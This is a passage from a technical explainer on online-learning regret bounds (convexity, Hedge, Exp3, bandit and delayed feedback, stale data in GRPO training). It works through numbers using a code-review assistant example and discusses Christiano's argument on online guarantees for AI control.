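Regret can grow much more slowly if the losses curve upward. A loss is strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least (H/2)‖θ − u‖², where θ is the point at which the tangent touches, u is any other point and H is a fixed positive number. Using the step size 1/(Ht) at step t, online gradient descent then has regret of at most

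G²(1 + ln T)/(2H).

Bartlett and colleagues credit the logarithmic rate to earlier work by Hazan and others. The proof is almost the same as for general convex losses. Smaller steps normally increase the distance term in the regret bound, but strong convexity adds a term to the convexity inequality that exactly cancels the increase.

The guessing game has losses of this kind. The squared difference has a second derivative of 2, so H = 2, and its slope is at most 2. The bound over 10,000 rounds is therefore about 10, compared with 200 for the best fixed step size. With steps of 1/(2t), gradient descent guesses the average of all the numbers so far.

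The loss in the two-model example is linear, so H = 0 and the logarithmic bound does not apply. Rakhlin describes linear functions as the worst convex losses for this reason. Developers can add curvature by penalising large parameters, but the penalty may move the system away from the best model. Bartlett and colleagues give an algorithm that sets the penalty based on the curvature of the losses so far. Its regret grows with ln T when the losses curve strongly, with √T when they are linear, and at rates in between when their curvature decreases over time.

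They also show that regret can still grow logarithmically if some losses are linear or even concave, provided that the average curvature up to each step stays positive and not too small. Here, the curvature of a loss is the largest H, possibly negative, for which the strong-convexity inequality holds between the current parameters and every other point of V.

### The sum and the last model

The bound limits only the total regret, so it doesn't guarantee that the last model the company deploys will be good. Suppose B does better than A by 20 units on each of the first 9,900 reviews, and A does better than B by 100 units on each of the last 100. B is the best model in hindsight by a wide margin. The assistant starts with A, as before, and loses 5,010 units relative to B while it learns to switch. During the last 100 reviews, p falls from 1 to 0 and the assistant gains 4,950 units relative to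 B. Its total regret is only 60 units, but it ends up relying entirely on A. If the company stopped training there and the usual kind of change returned, the assistant would lose 20 units more than B on every review.

A company that wants to keep one model can instead average the parameters from the whole deployment. In this example the average of p is 0.97, which is close to B. For convex losses, Orabona proves that the averaged model's expected loss on a new decision exceeds that of any fixed comparator by at most the expected regret divided by T.

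Low regret does not imply that errors cancel out over time, either. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies a different goal, that the average of the gradients tends to zero. In the guessing game, this would mean that the player's guesses are neither too high nor too low on average. The paper finds that, in general, neither this property nor low regret implies the other. When B is better by 20 units on every review, the gradient is always −20, but regret stops growing after 500 reviews. When the better model alternates and the assistant follows the leader, the average gradient is close to zero, but regret reaches about half of the total at stake.

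For a single decision, the bound guarantees even less. It limits only the expected loss given p, and the assistant still chooses between A and B at random. At p = 0.97, it has a 3% chance of following A in any review, even one where A's recommendation loses the full 100 units. Chance can also affect the total loss. By a standard inequality that Orabona uses for sums of this kind, the actual loss over 10,000 reviews has a 95% probability of being less than about 24,500 units above the expected loss. This margin also grows with √T, but here it is more than twice the regret bound.

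## What must be convex, and in which variable

The proof for gradient descent requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. The loss is minus the utility, so the utility must be concave in those parameters. Christiano writes of a convex loss, but summaries of his argument sometimes shorten the condition to "convex utility", which reverses it. In economics, that phrase instead describes a taste for risk.

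### Utility over outcomes and utility over parameters

Economists call a person's utility convex when each extra unit of money adds more utility than the one before. If utility is the square of the amount of money, a guaranteed 50 has a utility of 2,500, while an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5,000. Such a person prefers the gamble, while a person with concave utility prefers the guaranteed 50.

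The variable here is the outcome, whereas in the regret proof it is the set of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the company in the example with two review models likes risk. Each model's recommendation still has a single expected utility, so the assistant's expected utility is still linear in p, the probability of following model B, and the bound for gradient descent holds. Conversely, a cautious company gains no guarantee if its assistant is a neural network, because a utility that is concave in money need not be concave in the network's parameters.

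The two meanings coincide when the parameter is itself the amount that people value. For example, an assistant might adjust only the number of hours of testing for each change. If each extra hour helps less than the last, the utility is concave in the hours, and therefore in the parameter.

### Gradient ascent on a convex utility

When the utility is convex in the parameter, gradient ascent can settle on a poor value, and regret then keeps growing. Suppose a system has one parameter x between −1 and 1, and its utility in every round is (x − 0.2)². Training starts at x = 0.3, where the slope of the utility is 0.2, so gradient ascent increases x. The slope gets steeper as x grows, and x ends at 1, where the utility is 0.64. At x = −1 the utility would be 1.44. Regret therefore grows by about 0.8 per round, or about 8,000 over 10,000 rounds.

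The system never recovers, because the slope at x = 1 still points away from −1. The convexity line of the proof would require the shortfall of 0.8 to be at most −3.2. If training had started at x = 0.1, the system would have moved to the best point, x = −1.

### Choosing among fixed models at random

Randomising makes the same problem linear. If the system chooses −1 with probability p and 1 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.64 + 0.8p, so gradient ascent on p leads to the better point, −1, from any start.

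The method extends to any N fixed models, including neural networks. If the assistant follows model i with probability qᵢ, its expected loss is the sum of qᵢℓₜ(i), which is linear in the probabilities. The assistant has to draw one model and follow its recommendation. Averaging the networks' parameters would produce a new network, which could be worse than all of them.

Hedge is the standard algorithm for this setting. It gives each model a weight of 1, multiplies the weight by exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) after each decision, and follows each model with a probability proportional to its weight. To bound its regret, compare the total weight with the best model's weight. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, each decision multiplies the total weight by at most

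exp(−η × Hedge's expected loss + η²ρ²/8).

The total starts at N and can never fall below the best model's weight, which ends at exp(−η × the best model's total loss). Taking logarithms gives

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηρ²T/8,

and the best choice of η makes this ρ√(T ln N / 2). The proof uses only the range of the losses, so the models' parameters and internal structure do not matter. For 10,000 reviews with ρ = 100, the bound is as follows.

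| Candidate models | ln N | Regret bound | Share of the total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 5,900 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 18,600 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 26,300 | 2.6% |
| All networks of one design with a billion 16-bit parameters | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 740,000,000 | More than the total |

The bound rises slowly with N because it depends on the logarithm of N. In the last row, N is 2 to the power of 16 billion, and average regret falls to 1% of ρ only after about 5.5 × 10¹³ decisions. Cursor's edit-prediction model handles 400 million requests a day, so it would take about 380 years to make that many decisions. If Cursor considered only versions of one pretrained network that differ in a million 16-bit numbers, it would need a thousandth as many decisions, or less than five months of the same traffic.

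Computation is the larger obstacle. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, point out that algorithms of this kind need computing time proportional to N. For a billion 16-bit parameters, N has 4.8 billion digits, so no computer could store or update N weights.

### Infinite classes and smoothed inputs

If parameters can take any real value, N is infinite and Hedge's bound no longer applies. Low regret may then be impossible, even with unlimited computing power.

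Suppose each software change has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the assistant has to learn a threshold below which it should approve. An adversary first sends a change with a score of 0.5 and declares the assistant's recommendation wrong, whatever it is. If approval was right, the threshold must lie above 0.5, so the next change has a score of 0.75. If rejection was right, the next score is 0.25. The adversary can continue forever, because some interval of thresholds always fits all the answers so far. The assistant is wrong in all 10,000 reviews, although some threshold would have been right in every one. Guessing at random only halves the expected number of mistakes.

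The questions in this example form a mistake tree, in which each answer leads to a different next question. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each path fits some rule in the class. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) credits Nick Littlestone with proving that this dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that any online learner can guarantee when some rule in the class is always right. If the class has such trees of every depth, as thresholds do, the dimension is infinite.

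The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a learner must make. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes rules that answer "yes" at a single real number and "no" everywhere else. There are infinitely many such rules, but a learner that answers "no" until its first mistake makes at most one mistake, so the dimension is 1. For thresholds stored in 16 bits, a learner can halve the remaining candidates with each mistake, so it makes at most 16 mistakes.

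By the same argument, the dimension for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters is at most 16 billion, a bound too large to be useful for a company with 10,000 reviews. A more exact figure is hard to obtain because, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the dimension to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply the Littlestone dimension to the safe responses of language models and conclude from this result that the number of unsafe responses may be unpredictable, for attackers as well as developers. However, the result concerns the hardest possible classes and does not show that any particular model is unpredictable.

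The adversary in the threshold example has to choose scores with ever greater precision. Researchers on smoothed online learning rule this out by assuming that each input is partly random. In a common version, the adversary chooses a distribution for each input, but no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a fixed reference distribution.

Suppose scores are smoothed relative to the uniform distribution with σ = 0.1. The company can then run Hedge on 100,000 evenly spaced thresholds. Rounding a threshold to a neighbouring grid point changes the decision only for scores in a gap of width 0.00001. Each review has at most a 0.01% chance of landing in a given gap, and even the gap with the most reviews is unlikely to contain more than ten. Rounding then adds at most about 1,000 units to Hedge's bound of 24,000, for a total of 2.5% of what is at stake.

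Whether real inputs are smoothed depends on who produces them. Programmers who know nothing about the assistant's threshold will rarely submit a change that falls exactly on it. But an attacker who keeps adjusting a malicious change until the assistant approves it behaves much more like the adversary in the example.

### What convexity buys

For a finite class, then, low regret does not require convexity. Convexity mainly makes the computation efficient. *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) explains why no efficient algorithm is expected to achieve low regret for losses in general. If the same loss function appears in every round, an algorithm with low regret must come close to the function's lowest value. It must therefore solve a global optimisation problem, which is NP-hard for general non-convex functions. An efficient method for an NP-hard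 problem would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

A non-convex function can have the same gradient everywhere except in one small valley. The gradient outside the valley doesn't indicate where the valley is, so the number of evaluations needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A convex function cannot have such a valley, because it never falls below any of its tangents.

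More computing time can sometimes substitute for data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) constructs a class of rules that an algorithm can learn online with at most one mistake if it is allowed exponential time in each round. A regret bound that ignores computing time can therefore be correct but apply only to algorithms that are too slow to run in practice.

A smaller benefit of convexity is that the algorithm need not be random. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm can make average regret vanish on non-convex losses in general, because the adversary can predict the algorithm's next choice and assign it a high loss. The alternating sequence did this to an assistant that always followed the leading model, and an adversary can do the same to any other deterministic rule for choosing between A and B.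 In the convex version, the algorithm can choose p = 0.5, whose expected loss is only the average of the losses of A and B.

### Why softmax policies are not concave

A language model gives each possible output a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The expected utility is linear in the probabilities but not in the scores. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the expected utility can be non-concave in the scores even when the model faces a single situation and has a separate score for each output.

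Two outputs are enough to see the effect. Suppose the right recommendation is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing, and let θ be the score of the right one minus the score of the wrong one. Then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the gradient of the expected utility is 100p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the gradient is 25. If the right recommendation starts with a probability of one in a million, θ is −13.8 and the gradient is only 0.0001. The utility is convex in θ wherever p is below 0.5, so the gradient at the start understates the possible gain. Moving θ to +13.8 would gain almost 100 units, but the gain estimated from the tangent at the start is 0.003.

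With a step size of 0.01, the assistant makes almost no progress in 10,000 reviews. The probability of the right recommendation rises from 1.00 in a million to 1.01 in a million, and the assistant loses almost all of the 1,000,000 units at stake. It would need about a million reviews to reach p = 0.5 and a little over 100 more to reach 99%. With a step size 100 times larger, it would reach p = 0.5 in about 10,000 reviews, but a single result at that point would move θ by 25 and make the assistant almost certain of one recommendation.

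When training adjusts p directly, the gradient is always 100, and the assistant switches fully to the better model in 100 reviews. The possible behaviours are nearly the same as before, and only the variable has changed. This difference matters for Christiano's hope that a similar bound holds for neural networks if SGD can easily find the aligned model. In the example, the good policy is simple to describe and requires changing only one parameter, but training still takes a very long time to reach it from a bad start.

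The situation improves if training continues long enough on a fixed problem. The 2020 paper on softmax proves that the gradient is at least proportional to the product of the remaining shortfall and the probability of the best output. With exact gradients, the shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so total regret grows only as ln T. But the constants in this rate are poor, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes, and here they account for the first million reviews.

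Developers can avoid the flat region by minimising −ln p, which is convex in θ and has a gradient close to −1 when p is tiny. With a step size of 1, the assistant then passes p = 0.5 after 15 reviews. However, this trains the assistant on a different loss, and someone must supply the right recommendation for each change rather than just score the one the assistant gave.

A neural network also has a source of non-convexity that no choice of final loss removes. Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that its output is abx for an input x. If the correct output is x, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that softmax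 models with fewer parameters than outputs may be unable to represent the best policy.

### Losses that are convex in another variable

In the two-layer example, the loss is convex in the product c = ab, but training adjusts a and b. *Non-convex online learning via algorithmic equivalence* (Ghai, Lu and Hazan, 2022) studies losses that become convex after a change of variable. Under certain conditions on that change, gradient descent on the original parameters behaves almost like mirror descent on the convex problem. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by using a different measure of distance. The paper proves that the regret of gradient descent then grows no faster than T^(2/3).

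*Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) improves this bound to √T, the same rate as for convex losses. Over a million decisions, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The developers don't need to know which change of variable makes the loss convex, since they run ordinary gradient descent either way.

The conditions are essential. The 2026 paper constructs a smooth change of variable that violates them and a sequence of losses on which gradient descent has regret proportional to T. So even if an aligned model is easy to find in some other description of the network, the map between the network's parameters and that description must also be suitably regular. Even then the constants can matter, as the softmax example shows with a loss that is linear in p.

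### Learning with an optimisation oracle

Another line of research assumes that the learner can call an optimisation oracle, a hypothetical procedure that returns the model with the lowest total loss on any set of past decisions. Suggala and Netrapalli consider this assumption reasonable because simple methods such as SGD seem to find approximate global optima quickly in practice, even for deep networks.

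Hazan and Koren show that such an oracle can reduce the total computing time only from order N to order √N, apart from smaller factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their algorithm picks roughly √N models at random, so that it very probably includes one of the last √N models to lead the ranking. It competes with that model until the model has led for the last time, and then follows the few leaders that remain. For a million models, the time falls from the order of 1,000,000 to the order of 1,000. For the billion-parameter network, √N is still 2 to the power of 8 billion.

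Batch learning with the same oracle takes time proportional only to ln N, which is about 14 for a million models. A method that trains well on a fixed dataset therefore won't necessarily do well online. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) describes Hazan and Koren's result as mainly a lower bound on the number of oracle calls an online learner needs. But Avrim Blum had earlier found a similar gap without an oracle. Under cryptographic assumptions, some rules that are easy to learn from random examples are hard to learn online.

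A small change to the oracle removes the need for exponential computation. In *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018) let the learner add a random linear function of the parameters to the total loss before calling the oracle. The resulting algorithm, Follow the Perturbed Leader, draws new random coefficients before each decision and uses the parameters that minimise the perturbed total. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) in general. Suggala and Netrapalli improve the rate to √T, which is optimal.

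The random term stabilises the learner's choices. Rakhlin proves, without assuming convexity, that a hypothetical learner who could include the next loss in its minimisation would have regret that does not grow with T. A real learner's regret therefore comes from how much each new loss changes its choice. In a non-convex problem, one more review can move the minimum to a distant point. With the random term, any single review causes such a jump for only a small share of the possible draws.

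Ordinary regularisation does not have this effect. Agarwal and colleagues consider a one-parameter model with output max(wx, 0), the basic unit of many neural networks. The output is zero whether wx is −0.000001 or −1, so pulling w towards zero does not produce a safe compromise between positive and negative values. They argue that minimising the past loss plus a penalty on the size of w can't achieve sublinear regret here. Christiano attributes the regret bound to SGD's parameters being optimal for a regularised loss, but for a neural network this would not be enough to guarantee the bound even if it were true.

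The perturbed-leader bound is also hard to achieve in practice, because the code-review company would have to optimise the whole network again before each of the 10,000 reviews. Each optimisation would have to come within about 1 unit of the lowest possible total loss on all past reviews, or the oracle's errors could add more than 1 unit of regret per review. The bound also grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, with the other constants set to 1, it guarantees average regret below 1 only after 10²⁷ decisions. Suggala and Netrapalli note that a smaller "effective dimension" can replace d if many parameters can vary only slightly. They also give a version whose regret depends on how well the learner predicts each loss function, which would help if next week's reviews resemble last week's.

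### Local regret

Hazan, Singh and Zhang give up the comparison with the best model and ask only that the system stay close to a point where gradient descent would stop. They define local regret as

Σₜ ‖∇Fₜ(θₜ)‖²,

where Fₜ is the average of the last w loss functions. At the edge of the allowed set, the gradient counts only to the extent that a step against it would stay inside. Their algorithm takes gradient steps on the average of recent losses after each decision until the gradient is small. Its local regret is at most a constant times T/w², and no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

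The average is necessary because an adversary can randomly reverse the slope of a single loss, which no learner can anticipate. A longer window reduces local regret but requires more computation. With T = 10,000 and w = 100, T/w² is 1, and the algorithm takes on the order of a million steps, each using 100 past losses. *Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) extends the method to noisy gradients and to losses with non-smooth penalties.

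*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes three ways to minimise regret when the loss is not convex. One assumes an oracle that may be computationally intractable. Another minimises a local form of regret, based on a convex approximation around the strategies in use.

Low local regret is achievable, but it doesn't compare the system with an aligned model. In the example with utility (x − 0.2)², the system has zero local regret at x = 1, where it loses 0.8 per round relative to the best point. In the softmax example, the squared gradient is about 10⁻⁸ per review, so local regret over 10,000 reviews is about 0.0001, while the assistant loses almost everything at stake. A small gradient would imply a small loss relative to the best model if the gradient always grew in proportion to that loss. For softmax policies, the known inequality guarantees this only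 while the best output keeps a reasonable probability.

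## Learning from partial and delayed feedback

The bounds for gradient descent and Hedge assume that after every review the company learns the loss each alternative would have caused. In practice, it sees only the result of the recommendation it received. If the assistant asks for a correction, nobody finds out how the uncorrected change would have worked. Results also arrive after the assistant has reviewed many more changes. Partial and delayed feedback both raise the regret bound, though regret can still grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

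### A gradient from a single output

Feedback that reveals only the utility of the chosen output is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", which pays out only on the arm that the player pulls. It is enough to estimate a gradient. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives output y. The model's expected utility is the sum of π_θ(y)U(y) over all outputs, so its gradient is the sum of U(y)∇π_θ(y). Since ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y)∇ln π_θ(y), this gradient equals

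E[ U(y) ∇ln π_θ(y) ],

where the average runs over the outputs that the model itself gives. Developers can therefore draw one output, observe its utility and multiply it by ∇ln π_θ(y), which they can compute because they know the model. The result, a policy-gradient estimate, is unbiased: on average it equals the true gradient. If the company measures utility wrongly, it is an unbiased estimate of the wrong gradient.

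In the example with two review models, the assistant follows B with probability p and A otherwise, and sees only the loss of the model it followed, b for B or a for A. It estimates the slope as b/p if it followed B and −a/(1 − p) if it followed A. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is b − a, the slope it would calculate if it saw both losses.

The regret proof still works with such estimates, because the parameters at step t are fixed before the model draws its output. The only change is that G² must now bound the average squared length of the estimate, which includes its variance. For the two models, this average is b²/p + a²/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, with both losses at 100 units, G rises from 100 to 200. At p = 0.01, G is at least 1,000 if B loses 100 units, because the assistant rarely follows B and must weight each result from B by 100.

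Subtracting a constant from every loss reduces the variance without adding bias, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇ln π_θ(y) is zero. If the company subtracts 50 units from each loss, G at p = 0.5 falls back to 100.

### Why the assistant must sometimes act at random

An assistant that sees only its own results gets no evidence about B at p = 0, because it never follows B. Suppose again that B is better by 20 units on every review. With full information, an assistant that started at p = 0 lost 5,010 units. If it sees only its own results, it keeps following A and loses 200,000 units.

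One remedy is to keep p between γ and 1 − γ for some small γ. This costs up to γρT, because the assistant follows the worse model in at least a fraction γ of reviews. It also keeps G below about ρ/√γ, so the regret bound becomes

ρ√(T/γ) + γρT.

The best γ here is 2.9%, which gives a bound of about 88,000 units, compared with 10,000 under full information. With the best γ, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

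Random exploration is acceptable to the company only because the stakes are low. At least 290 of the 10,000 reviews follow the worse model, but each of those reviews can lose at most 100 units.

### Fifty possible outputs

A more careful proof restores the √T rate. The algorithm Exp3 runs Hedge on estimated losses: the output that the assistant chose gets its observed loss divided by its probability, and every other output gets zero. Hazan notes that these estimates can be very large, but that large ones are correspondingly rare. In Hedge's proof, each squared loss counts in proportion to the probability of its output. An output with probability q and loss ℓ therefore contributes, on average, q × q × (ℓ/q)² = ℓ², and the small probability cancels. With K outputs the total is at most Kρ² per decision, which leads to the bound that Orabona gives for Exp3:

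Regret ≤ ρ√(2KT ln K).

Suppose the assistant chooses among K standard responses, such as approval or a request for a particular kind of correction. The bounds below are for 10,000 reviews with ρ = 100.

| Possible outputs (K) | Hedge, full information | Exp3, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,900 | 16,700 |
| 50 | 14,000 | 198,000 |
| 1,000 | 18,600 | 1,175,000 (more than the total) |

With 50 outputs, the regret bound is 1.4% of the total at stake for Hedge with full feedback and 20% for Exp3 with bandit feedback. Bandit feedback accounts for a factor of √50, or about 7, and the other factor of 2 comes from a sharper inequality in Hedge's proof. Reducing the bound to 1% takes about 20,000 reviews with Hedge and about 3.9 million with Exp3. Orabona shows that another regulariser removes the √(ln K) factor from the bandit bound.

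Christiano draws a starker contrast in *Online guarantees and AI control*. He writes that regret is logarithmic in the size of the comparison class if a system can evaluate candidates it is not using, but typically linear if it has to try a candidate to find out how good it is. Suppose one of the 50 responses never loses anything and each of the others always loses 100 units. One review identifies the good response under full information, whereas an assistant with bandit feedback tries 24.5 bad responses on average before finding it, or about 500 if there are 1,000 responses. The √K in Exp3's bound is consistent with this linear growth, because the number of decisions needed to reach a given average regret grows in proportion to K ln K.

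Christiano adds that limited off-policy learning gives results between these extremes. A class of review models allows this kind of learning because many models make the same recommendation on a given change, so one result is evidence about all of them. If N models choose among K outputs, the proof for Exp3 extends to an algorithm called Exp4 and gives a bound of ρ√(2KT ln N). For a million models and two possible recommendations, this is about 74,000 units. If the company had to test each model separately, the bound would exceed 50 million. The bound therefore depends mainly on the number of distinct outputs, which is very large for a system that writes free text.

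Bandit bounds also need care when the environment reacts to the learner, as programmers may react to a lenient reviewer. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that the best output in hindsight then depends on the learner's own random choices, so a bound against each output fixed in advance no longer limits expected regret against the best one. For this case, a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, has a bound of 5.15√(KT ln K) + √(KT/ln K) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the code-review case with 50 outputs, that is 756,000 units. The alignment argument can avoid most of this increase if the overseers compare the learner with a particular aligned model, specified without reference to how the deployment turned out.

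### When only the parameters can vary

Policy gradients require a system with random outputs whose probabilities are known. The company might instead tune d numerical settings of a deterministic reviewer and see only the loss from each combination it tries. If the loss is convex in the settings, this problem is called bandit convex optimisation.

The learner can then randomise over the settings themselves. Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret*, draw the settings X from a normal distribution around the current point μ and observe the loss Y. In the simplest case, where every setting has variance σ², the gradient estimate is Y(X − μ)/σ². The derivation is the same as for a policy gradient, with the normal density in place of the output probabilities. The estimate is unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is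 the average loss over the normal distribution. Narrowing the distribution brings the smoothed loss closer to the original but makes the estimates larger, with squared length on the order of d/σ² when losses are close to 1. Early algorithms of this kind had regret of order √d × T^(3/4).

Bakhtiari and colleagues improve the best known regret bound for arbitrary sequences of convex losses from d^(5/2)√T to d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, Rajaraman and Han (2026) prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of d^(4/3)√T once T exceeds d^(10/3), even if the loss function never changes and only the observations are noisy. They credit two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with developing the proof under their guidance. The two rates differ by a factor of d^(1/6), which is 10 for a million settings.

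The guarantees are weaker for shorter deployments. Between d² and d^(10/3) decisions, the early rate of √d × T^(3/4) is optimal, and below about d² decisions, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. For a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸ decisions, which would take almost 7 million years even at Cursor's 400 million requests a day.

Even with few settings, the √T algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest. Bakhtiari and colleagues' bound contains L⁵, where L = 100 ln(100Td/δ) and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten settings, 10,000 decisions and δ = 1%, L⁵ is about 4 × 10¹⁶, so the bound far exceeds the total at stake. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) similarly says that one of the first algorithms would, in nearly all ordinary situations, do better than a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret that preceded theirs. For a single setting, *Bandit Convex Optimization*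 (2015) proves that regret of order √T ln T is possible, but the proof does not supply an algorithm.

This dependence on d is less severe for language models. Developers know exactly how each parameter affects the probability of each output, so they can use a single observed utility to estimate the gradient for all parameters at once. The variance of this estimate depends on the output probabilities and on the length of ∇ln π_θ(y), which need not grow with the number of parameters. However, the expected utility of a softmax policy is still non-concave in its parameters.

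### Results that arrive late

Christiano's goal of O(ρk√T) grows in proportion to the latency k. If the assistant reviews 100 changes before it can learn from the first, ρk√T is 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 units, the total at stake. Christiano worked through only k = 1 and expected larger values to behave similarly, but a better bound is available.

Suppose the company divides the reviews into blocks of k and keeps the parameters fixed within each block. There are now T/k decisions, each with stakes of kρ, so a √T bound becomes

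kρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

For k = 100 this is 100,000 units, a tenth of the earlier figure. The true constant is slightly larger because results from the end of one block arrive only during the next.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that avoids this complication. The company runs k copies of the learner and gives each copy every k-th review. The result of each copy's previous decision arrives before its next one, so each copy learns as if there were no delay. If one learner has regret of at most f(T) without delays, the k copies together have regret of at most k × f(T/k). For the two review models with k = 100, each copy handles 100 reviews with a bound of 1,000 units, and the total bound is again 100,000. This method wastes information because no copy learns from the others' results.

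A single learner does about as well if it applies each gradient when it arrives. Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) prove in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that online gradient descent has regret of order √D, where D here is the sum of all the delays and equals T when feedback is immediate. If every result takes k decisions to arrive, D is kT, so the regret is again of order √(kT).

The extra regret comes from parameter drift. While the learner waits for a gradient, it takes k − 1 other steps, which move the parameters by at most ηG(k − 1). This adds at most ηG²(k − 1) to the regret of each decision. Including this term in the proof for gradient descent changes the bound to DG√((2k − 1)T), where D is again the diameter of the parameter set, and shrinks the best step size by a factor of √(2k − 1). For k = 100, the bound is 141,000 units. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback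 for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) develops this separation of learning from drift into a general method that doesn't require knowing the delays in advance.

| Latency (k) | ρk√T | ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 44,700 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 316,000 |

The improved bound is below the total at stake whenever k is less than T, whereas the earlier bound required k to be less than √T. As a share of the total, the improved bound is √(k/T), so it depends only on T/k, the number of times the company can collect results and retrain. The bound is 10% of the total after 100 rounds of retraining and 1% after 10,000.

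No algorithm can improve on the √k factor in the worst case. In the earlier game, a fair coin decided which model lost 100 units on each review. If each flip instead settles 100 consecutive reviews, an assistant with a latency of 100 sees no feedback from a block until the block ends. It faces 100 flips worth 10,000 units each, and its expected regret against the better model in hindsight is about 40,000 units, ten times what it was with a new flip for each review.

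Delay increases regret much less when inputs and results are independent draws from one distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds a fixed amount to the regret, whereas in adversarial environments it multiplies the regret. If B is better by 20 units on average and at most 99 results are outstanding at any time, the delay adds at most 1,980 units. The effect is smaller because, if next month's reviews resemble last month's, old results are nearly as informative as new ones.

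Some software faults appear within an hour and others after a year. If these delays are random and average 99 reviews, Joulani and colleagues' results give a bound of about 134,000 units for the two review models. When a few delays are extreme, Ryabchenko and colleagues let the learner ignore those results. If 100 early reviews each take 9,000 reviews to produce a result and all other results are immediate, the delay term is √900,000, or about 950. Skipping those 100 reviews reduces it to 100, because each ignored decision adds at most a constant.

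Delay need not multiply the regret caused by bandit feedback. With 50 outputs and k = 100, running 100 copies of Exp3 gives a useless bound of almost 2 million units. For bandit convex optimisation, Ryabchenko and colleagues prove regret of order √D + T^(3/4)√d, where D is the sum of the delays, T the number of decisions and d the number of parameters. With one parameter, 10,000 decisions and a delay of 99, the two terms are each about 1,000. Joulani and colleagues leave open whether their bandit bound is the best possible, since a learner could use a block of identical losses to try several outputs.

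### Stale data in language-model training

Reinforcement learning of language models has a related problem. Long answers take time to generate, so many systems train the model while copies with older parameters are still producing answers. Developers call the resulting data stale. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay into the time an answer takes to generate and the time it waits in a queue. A strict limit on staleness can leave either the generators or the trainer idle.

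In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues measured how much staleness training can tolerate. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each problem, scores them, subtracts the group's mean score from each, and makes the answers that beat the mean more likely. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and updated the answer-generating copies only once every S training steps.

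Training was stable at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ with S = 8, but only at half that rate with S = 16. With S = 32, training collapsed even at the lower rate, with the reward rising at first and then falling abruptly. In all these runs, training stayed stable when the product of S and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The drift term in the convex bound depends on the same kind of product, step size times delay. In a convex problem, too large a product only raises the regret bound, but in these runs it destroyed what the model had learned.

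A lower learning rate may also only delay the collapse. Unstable runs collapsed after 32 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 steps at 10⁻⁷, whatever the value of S. With S = 32 and rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or less, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 steps. Most configurations had only one run, and none used the corrections for stale data other researchers have developed.

Such corrections can help considerably. In *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks when trained on data 16 steps old with a method that controls the alignment of gradients, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data. Other methods for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower, and uncorrected GRPO collapsed when the data were 32 steps old.

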